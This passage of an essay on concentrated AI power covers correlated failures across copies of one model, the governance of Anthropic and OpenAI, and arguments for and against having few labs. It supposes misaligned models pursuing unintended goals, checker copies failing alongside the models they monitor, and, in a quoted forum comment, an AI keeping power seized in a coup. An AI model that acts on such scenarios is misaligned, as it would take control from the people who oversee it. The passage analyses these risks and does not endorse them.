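Most of these routes require AI that obeys the people trying to take power, but AI that obeys no one is a separate danger. Dwarkesh Patel warns that if two labs' models do most of the world's work and those models are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, then most of the world's workforce is misaligned.

People make different mistakes, so a colleague can often catch an error. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, including any that are checking its work.

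Dividing the work among more labs would make failures more frequent but smaller, provided that flaws in their models are independent. Suppose each lab's model family has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If one family does all the work, there is a 1% chance that all of it fails. If two families share the work, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 2%, but the chance that both fail drops to one in 10,000. With ten families, the chance of at least one failure is nearly 10%, but a single failure affects only a tenth of the work.

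The benefit depends on the flaws being independent. If every lab's models had the same flaw, having ten labs would be no safer than having one. The flaws probably aren't entirely independent, because labs train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. Some also train their models on a competitor's answers.

The two dangers may also make each other worse. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with great power, with few people left to supervise it. A misaligned system could then keep that power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI instead handed power back to the plotter, that would at least be evidence that its developers had managed to make it obey.

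### Who governs the labs

Any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can decide most shareholder votes. The co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so four of them control it. The public's shares carry very little voting power for their price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November.

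However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The founders' share decides the other three. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to act through the directors it elects.

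Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust may not be fully independent of the founders, who helped choose the first trustees. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Employees' votes on such matters are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. The trust is therefore better protected against outside investors than against founders who have employees' support.

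KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management leave that decision to the board.

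OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety standards. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

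The foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, but its control comes from a special class of stock, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, adds that this stock gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", which OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. Bracy belongs to a coalition that wants regulators to pause OpenAI's share sale or attach conditions to it.

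Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to put safety ahead of profit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The company must by law consider the public as well as its investors, but its board decides how to weigh their interests and what to report about any harm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

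A legal right to overrule a chief executive may have little force in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was reinstated four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

The staff won because OpenAI could not replace them. A lab where AI did most of the research could ignore a walkout, whether the staff were defending the chief executive or trying to stop him.

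### Reasons for thinking concentration less dangerous

Anthropic defends leaving money and decisions to a smaller group of people as a way to make AI safer, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The article was describing the company's own share structure, but one can argue similarly for having fewer labs. A lab with many close competitors loses customers if it pauses to fix a dangerous model. Two labs that were far ahead could pause together, and inspectors would have only two companies to watch.

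This argument holds only if the two labs would rather cooperate than race. In Thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic says it will not slow down alone and will lose to its competitors unless its AI can improve itself. Two labs in that position may race just as hard as a larger group would.

Dylan Patel is somewhat reassured by how much of AI's value goes to customers. He guesses that the trading firm Jane Street might make $300 to $500 million from a megawatt for which Anthropic charges $100 million. If most customers gain on that scale, AI will enrich many companies besides the labs, and those companies will keep their political influence. Large customers can also pressure a lab directly. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*).

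But customers have this influence only while the lab wants to sell to them. A firm that makes $200 million from a megawatt will pay no more than that for it. If the lab expects to gain more by using the same megawatt for its own research, it will keep the chips. Patel sees this problem and calls his argument "my cope".

The labs also depend on people who could stop them. They rent most of their chips from other companies, although Anthropic is trying to depend on those companies less. Courts can enforce the labs' agreements, and California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy. A government could cut the power to a data centre, which is too large to hide. Before Anthropic's share sale, some investors worried that a Democratic-led Congress might crack down on AI in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

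All of this assumes that officials remain independent of the labs and respect the law themselves. An agency that ran on a lab's models would find it hard to switch them off. If the people trying to seize power were already in government, the government's authority over the labs would help them. Dylan Patel says he trusts neither the government nor the heads of the two labs.

Spreading powerful AI more widely also carries risks, because more people could misuse it. If 1,000 groups each had a dangerous model and a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%, compared with 0.2% if only two labs had one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says neither arrangement is automatically safe and questions whether anyone could effectively monitor such widespread capabilities. Dwarkesh Patel wants power to be widely shared, but he has not found a convincing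 way to achieve this, given that training a model costs the same however many people use it.

The case for concentration is strongest for attacks that need little computing power. At the 2028 rate in the workforce table, a group with one megawatt could run about 16,000 AI workers, while OpenAI could run 260 million. Sixteen thousand might be plenty to break into a hospital's computers, but replacing a country's army and civil service would take far more.
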